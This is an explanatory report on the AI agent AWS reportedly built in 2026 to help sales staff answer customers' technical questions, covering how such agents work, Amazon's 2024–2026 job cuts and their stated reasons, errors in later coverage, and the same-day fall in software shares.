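# The AI agent AWS built to answer technical sales questions after its 2026 job cuts

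## Who answers technical questions at AWS, and how an AI agent could

In March 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was building an AI agent to help its sales staff answer customers' technical questions. Thousands of AWS specialists had done this work, and some of them had just lost their jobs. AWS confirmed the project and said the agent "aggregates specialist knowledge from across AWS". McNamee reports in *Amazon Web Services building internal AI agents to automate functions* that AWS denied it was trying to replace workers with AI.

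AWS rents out computing power. Companies use machines in Amazon's data centres over the internet and pay for what they use, instead of buying servers and hiring people to run them. AWS says it has more than 200 services, from storage and databases to tools for machine learning. Some of them do nearly the same thing, and each has its own prices, limits and settings. Customers usually have to combine several, connect them to systems they already own, and meet their own security department's requirements and sometimes legal ones. Much of what a buyer needs to know before signing is therefore technical, and a salesperson who cannot get the answers may lose the sale.

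### The people between a customer and an answer

An AWS customer's first contact is the account manager, the salesperson responsible for that customer, who deals with bills, contracts and ways of spending less. Account managers take design questions to a solutions architect, a technical employee who works out how to build what the customer wants from AWS services. Customers don't pay for the architect's time, which AWS treats as a cost of selling. AWS urges startups to talk to an architect before they build anything.

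Solutions architects need to know something about everything. In SA Bootcamp's *My Day As AWS Solutions Architect & Hardest Part Of The Job*, an architect with more than six years at AWS recalls days when one team at a customer wanted to discuss Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and another had detailed questions about Ground Station, AWS's service for communicating with satellites. He found it very hard to keep up at that depth and later became a specialist.

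A specialist covers one technical field for many customers. TradingPedia (2026) gives cybersecurity and server networking as examples from the March report. Specialists belong to the sales organisation too. In its job posting *Worldwide Specialist Solutions Architect, GenAI, Customer Acquisition Team (CAT)*, AWS asks for people who can handle "advanced concepts and feature designs" for customers with complex problems. Specialists can bring in the service teams, the engineers who build and run each service, but only as a last resort, because time with customers takes engineers away from working on the service.

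Business development staff work alongside these people but answer fewer technical questions. They plan which customers AWS will approach to sell a technology, what it will offer them and which partner companies it will sell through. They also report what they hear to the engineers. Some come from the industry they sell to, such as healthcare or finance.

AWS also calls many of these people specialists, which makes any count of specialists unclear. In 2026 AWS advertised for a "Business Development Specialist" in networking whose main task was sales strategy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. FOX 13 News' *Amazon cuts hundreds of jobs in AWS cloud division* (2025) described specialists as people who help customers come up with product ideas and who sell existing services. That description fits business development staff at least as well as database experts. The March report was about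 technical specialists.

### One question, from the hospital and back

Suppose a US hospital keeps its patient database on old servers in its basement. The head of IT asks the AWS account manager whether the hospital can move the database to AWS and keep its encryption keys.

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key, a long secret number. AWS normally creates and protects its customers' keys in its Key Management Service (KMS), inside tamper-resistant machines that never release a key in readable form. "Keep our keys" could mean at least three things. The hospital might want to decide who can use its keys, which KMS already lets customers do. It might want to generate the key itself and give AWS a copy. Or it might want to keep the key somewhere AWS cannot reach.

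The account manager knows one part of the answer. AWS's *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* explains that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a hospital to accept a contract called a business associate addendum before it puts patient data on AWS. The account manager cannot answer the part about keys, so they write to the solutions architect, and the first delay is the wait for a free slot.

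The architect asks what database software the hospital runs and looks it up in AWS's *HIPAA Eligible Services*, the list of services that customers may use for patient data. The list includes KMS and, for six named database engines, Amazon RDS, the main managed database service. The architect has read about keeping keys outside AWS but has never set it up, and asks for a security specialist. The hospital has to wait because the specialist serves many other customers, and the architect has to explain the whole situation again to someone who has never heard of this hospital. Some details get lost, so a few questions go back to the head of IT.

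The specialist can say yes, because AWS offers an "external key store", in which the key stays on equipment the hospital owns. When AWS needs the key, KMS sends a request to a relay program the hospital runs, the relay passes it to the hospital's key equipment, and the result comes back the same way. The specialist will also warn that AWS's *External key stores* recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between the equipment and AWS. If the equipment fails, AWS cannot unlock the data until somebody repairs the equipment, though a database already running may carry on for a while with a key held in memory. If the hospital loses the key, nobody can ever recover the data.

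The specialist will probably also try to talk the hospital out of using an external key store. In *Key stores*, AWS rates all its options as equally secure, but it commits to 99.999% availability for keys in its standard store and not for keys in external ones. It recommends against external key stores unless the customer has an "explicit and unchangeable requirement" to keep keys outside AWS. A hospital that only wants to generate its own key and keep a backup can import a copy into the standard store and delete that copy from AWS whenever it likes.

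If the hospital's key equipment is unusual, the specialist may have to ask the service team, which adds a third wait. The answer then goes back through the architect and the account manager to the head of IT, who asks what happens if the internet connection goes down. Unless everyone is on the same call by then, the new question has to go through the same people again.

The explanations in this story might take an hour in all. The rest of the time is spent waiting for people to be available and repeating the background to each new person. McKinsey's *Lessons from our alliances* mentions a real customer, a financial institution that got a solution from a smaller competitor in two hours, while AWS needed several hand-offs between experts to produce something comparable.

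### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. In training it picks up a lot about the world, including much of what AWS has published about its services. But that knowledge stops at the date of the training data and excludes anything private, such as AWS's internal sales notes or this hospital's records. When a model lacks a fact, it can produce a false one that sounds as confident as a true one.

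Retrieval is the usual remedy. Software splits a collection of documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then answers from those passages and can cite the ones it used so that a person can check them. Many systems also run a keyword search, which is better at finding exact product names.

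An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data so that it can carry out a task in several steps. The developers give the model a description of each tool, such as a document search or a customer database look-up. The model can then output a request to use a tool instead of an answer. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model either requests another tool or writes its answer. An agent can therefore search again with better terms if the first results are missing something, which a system that retrieves only once cannot do.

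Such an agent could take the hospital's question directly from the account manager. It might first pull up the customer record, which shows that the hospital runs PostgreSQL, one of the six eligible engines. It would search for the rules on patient data and find the list of eligible services and the contract requirement. A second search, on customer-held keys, would return the documentation on key stores, including its warnings. The model could then draft a reply saying that the answer is yes, through an external key store, once the hospital has accepted the contract. The reply would add that AWS advises against using such a store unless a rule requires it, and that importing a key may be enough. This could take a minute or two, perhaps while the account manager is still talking to the hospital. The question about the internet connection would take another minute.

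The agent removes the waits, but it also removes two people who would have read the answer before the hospital did. An account manager who could not answer the question is unlikely to spot a mistake in the reply. The agent can easily make one because AWS's own pages conflict. A post on the AWS security blog states that KMS "is not an eligible service" under HIPAA, while the July 2026 list of eligible services includes it. Both pages closely match the hospital's question, so a search that ranks passages only by meaning could return the outdated post. To prevent this, the developers would have to make the search account for dates or remove the post.

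### Which parts of the job an agent can reach

Nearly everything the specialist told the hospital is in AWS's public documentation. Specialists do the same kind of looking up and explaining when they compare services that do similar jobs, check limits and eligibility, or describe how a feature works to someone who has never used it. They already try to do less of this in person. The architect in SA Bootcamp counts writing blog posts and workshops among a specialist's main goals, because one person cannot talk to so many customers. An agent takes this further by finding the right paragraph and fitting it to the customer's case.

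Judgement begins with asking why the hospital wants to keep its keys. When AWS announced external key stores in 2022, it reported that some customers had asked for the feature without any rule requiring it. All of them settled for keys held in AWS after weighing the cost of running the equipment. An agent can also ask for the reason and quote the advice. It is less able to find out whether the "requirement" the head of IT mentions is a law, a policy the board could change next month, or a habit from when the hospital kept its servers in the basement.

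The law itself may change. US regulators have proposed that hospitals encrypt patient data to "prevailing cryptographic standards", but the EHR Association objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal does not name those standards. The rule will not arrive before July 2027, so anyone designing a hospital system now has to guess what it will require. A wrong guess could be hard to correct, because AWS warns that a customer cannot change the key of an RDS database once it is in use. To switch keys, the hospital would have to copy or migrate its data to a new database, and the simplest method AWS describes involves a long outage.

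Other facts don't appear in any AWS document. Before joining AWS, the same architect worked for the telephone company Verizon, where he wanted to use an AWS service that suited his design. Verizon's security staff had not approved it, and the company already had a licence for a rival product, so he built a workaround. An agent could have recommended the AWS service on technical grounds without knowing that Verizon had reasons not to use it.

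Specialists also need customers' trust. AWS advertises for specialists who will "build trusted technical relationships" and act as advisers. A hospital's head of security who is about to approve moving every patient's record may well want to question a person who has seen such a move go wrong. Specialists also answer for their advice. An account architect can always pass a hard question on to a specialist, but for the specialist, as the architect puts it, "the buck stops with you".

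It is harder to say how much of the hands-on work an agent could do. The architect describes a customer whose application produced log records faster than AWS's monitoring service could take them in. He proposed a couple of solutions, and after some discussion the customer adopted one that worked. Language models write code and configuration files well, so an agent could do a fair share of such a job if the customer gave it access to the system. For the hospital, it could draft the settings for the relay program. Somebody would still have to install the key equipment and, before any patient data moved, unplug the cable to see what happened. AWS was still hiring for such work in August 2026, when Amazon advertised for "hands-on" specialists to guide customers through rebuilding applications or designing new systems (*AI Specialist SA*, 2026).

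The job postings don't say how much of a specialist's week is spent looking things up, so they don't show how much of the work an agent could take over. AWS's posting for generative AI specialists does ask them to write guidance for the wider group of solutions architects and to tell product teams what customers need. An agent that answers from this guidance depends on specialists to keep writing it, and much of what they write comes from talking to customers.

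## What was reported in March 2026, and what AWS confirmed

The Information published its report on Tuesday 24 March 2026 under the headline "AWS Accelerates Internal AI Agents Following Staff Cuts". Its reporter, Kevin McLaughlin, wrote that AWS was developing AI to automate functions in sales, business development and other groups where, according to The Information, it had recently laid off "hundreds of employees or even more". The agent for technical questions was his first example. The main claims came from different people:

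| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AWS is developing an agent that helps sales staff give customers fast answers to technical questions | Two people who had used the technology; an AWS spokesperson confirmed the project |
| The agent handles some of the workload of thousands of technical specialists | The Information |
| Amazon's January job cuts included technical specialists | One unnamed source |
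| The automation appears to target the work of groups that lost staff | Former AWS employees |
| AWS isn't trying to replace workers, and AI was not behind most of the cuts | AWS spokespeople |

The first claim has the strongest support because users and AWS agree on it. AWS described the agent as still in development, but if two people had already used the technology, some version of it was running by March.

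The claim about the January cuts comes from one person, and accounts of what that person said differ. McNamee writes only that the cuts included technical specialists, which would be true even if only a dozen had lost their jobs. TradingPedia makes a stronger claim, which it attributes to a former AWS employee, that AWS cut many specialist roles. Neither version is surprising, because AWS had also cut specialists in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon's AWS cloud computing unit cuts at least hundreds of jobs* (2025).

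The former employees were well placed to know what work the shrunken groups used to do, but probably less able to know why executives chose those groups. An overlap between the agents and the cuts is also weak evidence of a plan. AWS was building agents for several parts of its sales work (it had just launched one for dealing with partner companies), so some were likely to cover the work of whichever sales groups had lost people.

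### What AWS said the agent is for

The AWS spokesperson said that the agent "aggregates specialist knowledge from across AWS" and that specialists would be able to "focus on the most complex, high-value customer challenges".

The first phrase suggests that the agent covers many technical fields, so a salesperson with a question about both encryption and networking could ask it instead of finding two specialists. AWS did not say where the knowledge comes from. It could come from guidance that specialists write for colleagues to reuse, their replies to past questions, recordings of calls, or some mixture. An old email reply is riskier to reuse than guidance because it was written for one customer and may be wrong for the next. AWS also did not say who keeps the knowledge up to date, which becomes harder when some of the people who supplied it have left.

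The second phrase describes how specialists will spend the time the agent saves, but not how many specialists AWS will employ. Suppose ten specialists each spend 40% of their week on questions the agent can answer. The remaining work would fill six people's weeks. AWS could keep all ten and give them more hard problems, or keep six who work only on hard problems. The spokesperson's description would be accurate in either case, because the specialists who stayed would be concentrating on complex work.

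Which of these happens depends largely on how much difficult work is waiting. If customers now give up because they can't get a specialist's time, or if specialists turn away difficult projects to answer routine questions, AWS has a reason to keep all ten. The long waits in the hospital example would suggest such a backlog if they are typical, but AWS has published no figures on wait times.

It is also unclear which customers will still get a person. "Complex" and "high-value" are different criteria, and a small hospital that spends little with AWS could have a very hard question about its encryption keys. The hospital would get a specialist if AWS assigns them by difficulty, but its account manager may have to rely on the agent if AWS assigns them by contract size. AWS also has not described how a person or software would recognize that a seemingly routine question is not routine.

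AWS spokespeople added that the company wanted to relieve staff of repetitive tasks so that they could do higher-level work. In a 2025 memo to employees, quoted by Fortune (2025), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that AI would make Amazon more efficient and so "reduce our total corporate workforce" within a few years, though he also expected it to create new roles. His forecast is compatible with what the spokespeople said in March, since a company can sincerely want to help its staff and later find that it needs fewer of them.

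### AWS's explanation of the cuts

AWS also said of the jobs it had already cut that "AI was not the reason behind the vast majority of recent role reductions." The spokesperson said the changes were meant to strengthen AWS's culture and teams by removing layers, increasing ownership (roughly, making individuals responsible for results) and reducing bureaucracy. Amazon had given similar reasons for its wider cuts. According to Stocktwits' *Amazon To Cut 16,000 Jobs In Latest Bid To Cut Bureaucratic Flab*, it said it aimed to reduce layers and bureaucracy with both the 14,000 job cuts announced in October 2025 and the 16,000 announced the following January.

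On an ordinary reading, AWS denied that AI caused most of the cuts but allowed that it caused some. The spokesperson didn't say how many, and the number could be large. If "recent role reductions" meant all 30,000 jobs in Amazon's two announcements and "the vast majority" meant 95% of them, the other 5% would be 1,500 people. The Information put the cuts in AWS's sales, business development and related groups at hundreds or more. If there were several hundred, AI could have been the reason for all of them without making the statement false, though the wording is no evidence that it was. The spokesperson may also have meant only AWS's cuts, in which case the remainder would be smaller.

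"The reason" is also a narrow phrase. A manager who has to cut a tenth of a team to save money might pick the jobs that software seems most likely to take over soon. In that case, AWS could truthfully say that AI was not the reason for the cut, even though the people affected could truthfully say that they lost their jobs because of AI.

The explanation about layers is also hard to apply to specialists. Removing layers usually means cutting managers who manage other managers. A security specialist who advises customers is not obviously part of a layer in that sense, though the job might count as one if a layer means any hand-off between a customer and an answer. AWS did not say which of its reasons applied to the specialists it cut.

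Finally, the statement covers only past cuts. AWS made no commitment about how many specialists it would employ once the agent was working.

### What is still unknown

The published accounts of the report do not identify the agent by name or the language model behind it. They include no launch date, no measure of accuracy, and no count of the sales staff who use the agent or the specialists it affects.

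The most important missing information is probably the agent's accuracy, since account managers are unlikely to spot its mistakes. It would help to know how often specialists agree with its answers in each field, and how often it passes a question to a person instead of guessing. A single overall percentage would be of little use, because an agent that is right about prices 99 times in 100 but about encryption only 80 times in 100 would be useful for pricing questions and risky for encryption questions.

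The number of users also matters because a trial with fifty salespeople would have almost no effect on the workload of thousands of specialists, while a tool open to the whole sales force might have a large one. Without that number or the number of questions the agent answers, nobody outside AWS can estimate how much work it has taken over. AllMind AI's *Amazon Web Services develops AI to automate sales functions* forecasts that the project could add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points to AWS's operating margin within 6 to 18 months, but AWS has released no data from which to calculate such a figure.

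Web searches turn up nothing about the agent more recent than the coverage of the March report, although they can miss recent news. AWS may have dropped the project, merged it into another tool, or released it internally under a name that no outsider has connected with the report.

### Mistakes in later accounts

Many websites retold the story, and several got it wrong. The most common mistake is about who uses the agent. The Information described a tool that helps sales employees answer customers, so customers deal with a salesperson rather than the agent. Parameter instead described agents "designed to supplant sales representatives and technical support personnel". TradingPedia correctly says that the agent supports sales staff, but it also says that the agent "will handle technical customer questions", which readers could easily take to mean that customers talk to it directly.

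The difference matters for safety as well as for jobs. A salesperson can hold back an answer that looks odd, ask the agent again, or call a specialist. A customer using the agent alone would have to know when to do that.

The word "thousands" caused more confusion. In McNamee's account, the agent handles some of the workload of thousands of specialists. AllMind AI changed this to work "previously handled by thousands", and STEEPWORKS's *AWS Accelerates Internal AI Agents Following Staff Cuts* refers to functions "previously performed by thousands of specialists". Omitting "some" suggests that the agent does the whole job, and adding "previously" suggests that the specialists no longer do it. A reader could conclude that AWS had replaced thousands of people. The reported cuts were in the hundreds or more, and technical specialists were only part of them, alongside sales and business development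 staff.

STEEPWORKS went further and wrote that AWS was using AI "to reduce headcount". No source in the report is known to have said this. The former employees said the automation appeared to target work in groups that had lost staff, and AWS denied that it was trying to replace anyone.

EMARKETER's *AWS develops AI agents to automate sales workflows after mass layoffs* says AWS laid off tens of thousands of workers "in the fall". Amazon announced 14,000 cuts that autumn, but that figure is for the whole company, not just AWS. The total reaches tens of thousands only with the 16,000 cuts from January. EMARKETER also lists marketing among the functions AWS wants to automate, while The Information named sales and business development.

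Metodo Viral's *Software stocks plunge after report on new Amazon AI agents* differs most from the other accounts. It describes an agent that qualifies sales leads, responds to security incidents, and configures and repairs networks. Metodo Viral seems to have mistaken cybersecurity and server networking, which other accounts give as examples of specialists' fields, for tasks that the agent performs. An agent that defended a network against attacks, rather than just answering salespeople's questions about security, would need permission to change live systems, and nobody reported that this one has it.

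Metodo Viral also says that the agent is "reportedly already" doing specialists' work and that Amazon partly justified the 16,000 job cuts by pointing to the advance of automation. AWS confirmed only that it was developing the agent, and Amazon said the cuts were meant to reduce layers and bureaucracy.

### The fall in software shares

Shares in software companies fell sharply on the day of the report. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, an exchange-traded fund that is the usual measure of the sector, lost 4%, its largest one-day fall since 23 February, according to the MarketWatch figures in Oninvest's *Echoes of the 'software apocalypse'*. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers and deals, fell 6.2%, and Microsoft fell 2.7%. The wider market barely moved, with the S&P 500 index of large US companies closing down 0.37%, according to the Reuters market summary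 carried by Malay Mail (2026).

Bloomberg connected the fall with AWS in *Atlassian, US Software Stocks Tumble Anew*, where Wittenstein (2026) wrote that the report had "rekindled the disruption fears" of recent months. The Information drew the same connection that afternoon in a short item on software shares. It said AWS was using AI to free sales and business development staff for strategic work, but investors "apparently see this as more AI-related disruption".

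The Information published its report at 9:00 in New York, half an hour before the stock market opened. The software fund was already down 3.9% by 10:35, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), and its *Stock Market Update* (2026) for 13:05 gave the same figure. So nearly all of the day's fall came in the first 65 minutes of trading. That timing is consistent with a reaction to the report, but also with a reaction to other news from overnight or early that morning, and there was plenty of it.

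MarketWatch found traders on social media blaming the fall on a feature that the AI company Anthropic had released, which lets people use their phones to give its model, Claude, tasks to carry out on their desktop computers. The day before, Anthropic had also published data indicating that people were starting to use Claude for office, financial and management tasks as well as for coding. A Wall Street trader gave MarketWatch another explanation: analysts at the bank JPMorgan had downgraded the German software company SAP because they doubted it could adapt quickly to AI agents, and investors then sold other software shares too.

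Early coverage did not single out AWS. At 10:18, Glover (2026) reported in the financial magazine Barron's that Salesforce was down 4.1% and suggested general worry about AI as the cause. His article, *Salesforce and Other Software Stocks Are Plummeting as AI Jitters Return*, did not mention the report.

Private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, were another source of worry. Ares Management and Apollo Global Management limited withdrawals from such funds. Oninvest, summarising Bloomberg, links the rush to withdraw to concerns about loans to software makers and other businesses that AI might harm. The war in Iran was also pushing up oil prices, but this explains less, because it affected all shares and semiconductor shares were still up 1.1% at 13:05.

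It is also not obvious why an internal AWS tool should hurt Salesforce. AWS might later sell the agent to other companies, as Metodo Viral predicts, but it announced no such plan. A better explanation is that many software companies charge for each person who uses the product, so a customer that employs fewer salespeople buys fewer subscriptions. On that view, the AWS report was a sign of what other companies might do with their own sales teams. Anthropic's new feature raised the same fear about office workers in general.

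The pattern of losses doesn't show whether the AWS report or Claude's new feature caused the drop. HubSpot, which makes products for sales and marketing teams, lost about 9%, which fits the AWS report. UiPath, which sells software that automates routine work on office computers, lost about as much, and its business is closer to what Claude's new feature does. Investors had also been selling software shares for months. The fund ended the day down 23% for the year, so it had already lost about 20% before the report appeared.

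## Job cuts among AWS sales and technical staff, 2024 to 2026

When AWS said in March 2026 that AI was not behind most "recent role reductions", it did not specify which reductions it meant. AWS had cut its own staff twice in the previous two years, and Amazon had made two much larger cuts to office staff across the company. Reports mention specialists in only two of these four rounds. Reuters reported in July 2025 that specialists were among those cut, and The Information, citing a single unnamed source, reported that the January 2026 cuts included them.

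| Round | Jobs cut | Groups that lost jobs | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Several hundred in AWS sales, marketing and services; a few hundred in store technology | Training, sales operations, checkout technology | Self-service training, duplicated roles, new plans for shop technology |
| July 2025 | Hundreds at AWS | Several teams, including specialists | A review of priorities |
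| October 2025 | About 14,000 across Amazon | Programme managers, designers, scientists and software engineers, among others | Culture and too many layers |
| January 2026 | About 16,000 across Amazon | In Washington State, mainly software engineers, with some solutions architects and sales staff | Fewer layers, more ownership, less bureaucracy |

### Complaints about technical help in 2023

AWS was already changing how customers got technical help before any of these cuts. In November 2023 Matt Garman, then its head of sales and marketing, told his staff that he would reorganise them from 1 January 2024. In a memo that GeekWire published in full, he wrote that customers valued AWS's expertise but wanted the company to understand their industries and countries better. One of the six changes he listed was to "land more specialist and technical expertise close to customers".

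Citing an internal memo and people who knew the plans, The Information reported in December that Garman would change how AWS assigned technical staff because some customers were unhappy with the current arrangement. He would also merge teams that had developed conflicting sales strategies. The headline called these teams "fiefdoms". AWS told SiliconANGLE that this was the reorganisation Garman had already announced. In its published reply, AWS disputed claims about its growth but did not address the customer complaints.

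Slowing growth was the commercial reason for the job cuts. AWS's revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2023, down from growth of more than 30% in 2021 and early 2022. In the same quarter, Microsoft's cloud business grew 29% and Google's grew 22%. AWS countered that its rivals were growing from a much smaller base and that it had added the most revenue in dollars.

Garman's memo does not mention software replacing anyone's work, and coverage from that time describes AI as something for AWS to sell. AWS therefore had a reason unrelated to automation for reorganising its technical staff, more than two years before anyone reported on the specialist agent. A specialist who lost their job in 2025 or 2026 could have lost it in a later stage of the same reorganisation.

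Moving experts closer to customers can require more of them. If one central security specialist served ten countries, giving each country its own would take ten people. Merging teams that do the same work reduces the number needed, because some roles become duplicates. The memo did not mention layoffs, and the company declined to tell GeekWire how the changes would affect jobs.

The complaints also gave AWS a reason to want an agent, because a tool that any account manager can question brings a specialist's knowledge closer to the customer without moving staff. The problem Garman set out to fix in 2023 could therefore have led to both the staff changes and the software. He still treated specialists as important. In a leadership update that Amazon published after he became AWS's chief executive in 2024, he called their organisation "the glue that connects our service teams to our customers"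 and combined it with the group that works with partner companies.

### April 2024: trainers and sales operations

The first cuts came on 3 April 2024, three months after the reorganisation took effect. The Information said the sales cuts were probably part of that reorganisation, according to a Reuters summary in BusinessToday (2024).

AWS's explanation supports this only in part. In an email to staff, quoted by GeekWire, Garman wrote of "reducing duplication and inefficiency". A spokesperson said in CRN's *AWS Confirms 'Several Hundred' Layoffs In Sales, Marketing, Global Services Teams* that AWS had found duplicated jobs in programme management and sales operations. A reorganisation that merges teams would probably reveal such duplicates. But the training and certification staff lost their jobs because AWS had decided to invest in self-paced courses and leave live teaching to partner companies.

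That decision moved some work from people to software, though nobody described it as AI. Once someone has made a digital course, any number of people can take it without an instructor repeating the class. People can reuse a specialist's written guidance in the same way.

Some headlines made the April cuts sound more relevant to specialists than they were. Rama's *AWS Plans to Lay Off Hundreds of Tech, Sales, and Marketing Staff* used "tech" for people who developed technology for physical shops. Amazon was removing its "Just Walk Out" system, which lets shoppers leave without stopping at a till, from its larger grocery stores. No account of the April cuts mentions solutions architects or specialists. The sales cuts were also small, since even 500 jobs would have been less than 1% of the 60,000-person organisation.

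AWS made the cuts even though its operating profit in the last quarter of 2023 was 38% higher than a year earlier and it was advertising thousands of jobs at the time.

### July 2025: Jassy's forecast and the first cuts to specialists

On 17 June 2025 Andy Jassy sent Amazon's employees the memo in which he predicted that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. In extracts published in CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*, he reasoned that AI agents would change how employees worked, so that some existing jobs would need fewer people and other kinds of work would need more. He admitted it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time".

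AWS cut hundreds of jobs a month later, on 17 July. Several workers told Reuters they learned of the cuts from emails that morning, which also said their computers were being deactivated. Reuters could not establish how many people had lost their jobs, but it named specialists as one of the groups affected.

The "specialists" cut in July may not have been the people who answer technical questions, since Reuters's description of their work also fits business development staff. TechRepublic's *Amazon's AI Revolution Leaves Some AWS Workers Behind* (2025) reports, citing anonymous sources, that most of the cuts fell on marketing and outreach. This makes it more likely that many of the specialists planned sales of a technology rather than advising on its design.

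AWS's written explanation was so general that it gives little indication of why the company chose specialists. AWS said it had decided to remove some roles after "a thorough review of our organization", and that this was necessary "as we continue to invest, hire and optimize resources". It had used nearly the same sentence in April 2024 about cutting the jobs of trainers and checkout developers.

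The statement did not mention AI, but the company was evidently asked about it, and accounts of its answer differ. PYMNTS's *Amazon Eliminates Hundreds of Cloud Computing Jobs* reports that Amazon insisted the cuts were unrelated to AI and resulted from a search for areas to streamline. *Amazon's AWS cuts hundreds of jobs amid strategic review, downplays AI role* (Malik, 2025) reports the weaker claim that the cuts were "not primarily AI-driven". Neither article quotes Amazon directly on this point, but PYMNTS's version carries slightly more weight because PYMNTS had its own statement from a spokesperson.

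If PYMNTS is right, Amazon denied that AI played any part in the cuts, including the specialists' jobs that day. Malik's version leaves open the possibility that AI was the main reason for a minority of the cuts, or a lesser reason for all of them.

### October 2025 and January 2026: 30,000 office jobs

Beth Galetti, Amazon's senior vice president in charge of human resources, announced 14,000 job cuts in October 2025. DW reported that she told employees the company would go on "reducing in some areas and hiring in others" into 2026. Amazon's profit in the latest quarter had risen nearly 40% to about $21 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

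When Amazon presented those results, Jassy said that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to culture. He said that a company that grows as fast as Amazon had for several years ends up with "a lot more people than what you had before" and "a lot more layers".

On 28 January 2026 Amazon published Galetti's message announcing the other 16,000 job cuts. She gave the aims as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and presented the cuts as a continuation of October's, because some teams "did not complete that work until now". Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) had reported the same a week earlier, citing people briefed on the plans, who said managers could make cuts in October or wait until the new year.

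The two rounds therefore look like a single programme, and Jassy's explanation for the October cuts presumably applies to much of January's too. Together they were the largest layoff in Amazon's history, according to OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026). They equalled nearly 9% of the company's office jobs, which SpaceDaily's *Amazon to cut 16,000 jobs worldwide* (2026) puts at 350,000.

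Galetti's January message does not mention AI. CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs* quotes a separate memo to AWS staff from two AWS executives, one who ran infrastructure and one who ran applied AI products. They wrote that AWS wanted to be "the world's largest startup" and that this "requires us to continue evolving our structure". The memo gives no reason specific to salespeople or specialists.

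Galetti wrote that announcing broad cuts every few months was "not our plan", though each team would keep making adjustments. Smaller cuts followed. In July 2026 Amazon cut an undisclosed number of jobs in the division that builds its large AI models (Millward, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, 2026). In October it cut hundreds more in retail engineering, customer service and support for sellers (Bishop, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, 2026). On 1 December it cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in its books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources teams (Betz, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions AWS's sales or technical staff.

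### What the Washington State filing shows

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger US employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff. The WARN notice that Amazon filed in Washington, its home state, for the January round covered about 2,200 jobs and listed their titles. It is the best public evidence of who was cut because it comes from Amazon rather than unnamed sources.

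CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* describes the list. Software development engineers were the largest group, with hundreds of jobs across three grades. Product managers, project managers and other kinds of engineer came next. The list also included several jobs that involve selling technology or advising the people who buy it:

- technical business developers, who work on sales of a particular technology
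- solutions architects
- customer success managers, who help existing customers get results from what they have bought
- partner sales managers, who sell through or alongside other companies

These titles fit the groups that The Information described in March 2026 as having lost staff. The filing does not show whether the cuts included technical specialists. AWS job postings use the title "specialist solutions architect", so a solutions architect listed in the filing could be a generalist who looks after a few customers or a specialist in a field such as encryption.

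The filing also doesn't give a count for AWS. It covers Amazon as an employer, so a software engineer on the list could have worked on cloud databases, the shopping site or the Kindle. Solutions architects are more likely to have worked at AWS, but CRN gives no number for that title. Some people whose jobs were listed may also have stayed at Amazon, because the company gave most US employees 90 days to find another role there.

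Washington accounted for only about 14% of the 16,000 job cuts. The Spokesman-Review puts Amazon's corporate staff in the Seattle area at about 67,000, or about 19% of the company's office jobs, so the cuts evidently did not fall evenly across locations. A list of Washington job cuts may include especially few sales staff if they work near their customers.

Adding up the notices from other states would not solve the problem, because some mix office staff with shop workers. California's notices listed 4,865 layoffs at ten locations, according to Newsweek figures in the Miami Herald, but most of those came from closing Amazon Fresh grocery shops.

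AWS declined to tell CRN how many employees had lost their jobs, what they did or which parts of the business they worked in. It has kept such numbers private for years. When Amazon cut 9,000 jobs in March 2023, AWS said only that it was losing a "small, single-digit percentage" of its staff. According to CRN's *5 Top AWS Executives Who Resigned, Departed In 2023* (2023), AWS also refuses to say how many people it employs, so the percentage cannot be converted into a number of jobs.

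If Amazon had spread the 16,000 cuts evenly over its 350,000 office jobs, a sales organisation of 60,000 would have lost about 2,700 people. This estimate is unreliable because the 60,000 figure dates from 2023 and nothing suggests that Amazon cut evenly. The Information's "hundreds of employees or even more" is vaguer, but it is based on reporting about the groups in question.

### How well Amazon's explanations fit together

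Most of the statements are compatible when read in date order. In June 2025 Jassy expected AI to reduce the workforce over the next few years. In July the company denied that AI was the cause, or at least the main cause, of the job cuts at AWS. In October Jassy said that AI was not driving the cuts "right now", which left open the possibility that it would later. These statements are consistent with the company expecting AI to replace some jobs but believing that this had not yet begun.

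AWS's March 2026 statement ruled out AI as a cause of the "vast majority" of cuts, rather than all of them. Going by PYMNTS's version of the July denial, the company had moved from denying AI any role to allowing for a small one. That could reflect a real change, since AI agents were improving quickly over those eight months. It could equally be an accident of wording, since the statements came from different people and concerned different sets of jobs. Amazon has never said when the effect Jassy predicted would begin, or how outsiders would recognise it.

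Accounts of the October cuts also disagree about whether Amazon mentioned AI as a reason. CRN's article on the Washington filing said the company had cited "organizational changes and AI transformation". CRN's article on Jassy's plans, published at about the same time, mentioned only organisational changes and restructuring. The first version need not contradict Jassy, because "AI transformation" can mean reorganising a company to build and sell AI faster, and people can lose their jobs in that process without software taking over their work.

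Amazon's explanation that it was removing layers of management is harder to reconcile with the Washington list. The list includes directors and senior managers, but the largest group was software engineers, and those at the lowest of the three grades normally manage nobody. Amazon may have cut some of them because it merged their teams or dropped their projects. Galetti's other two aims, ownership and less bureaucracy, could cover such cases, but they are broad enough to cover nearly any job.

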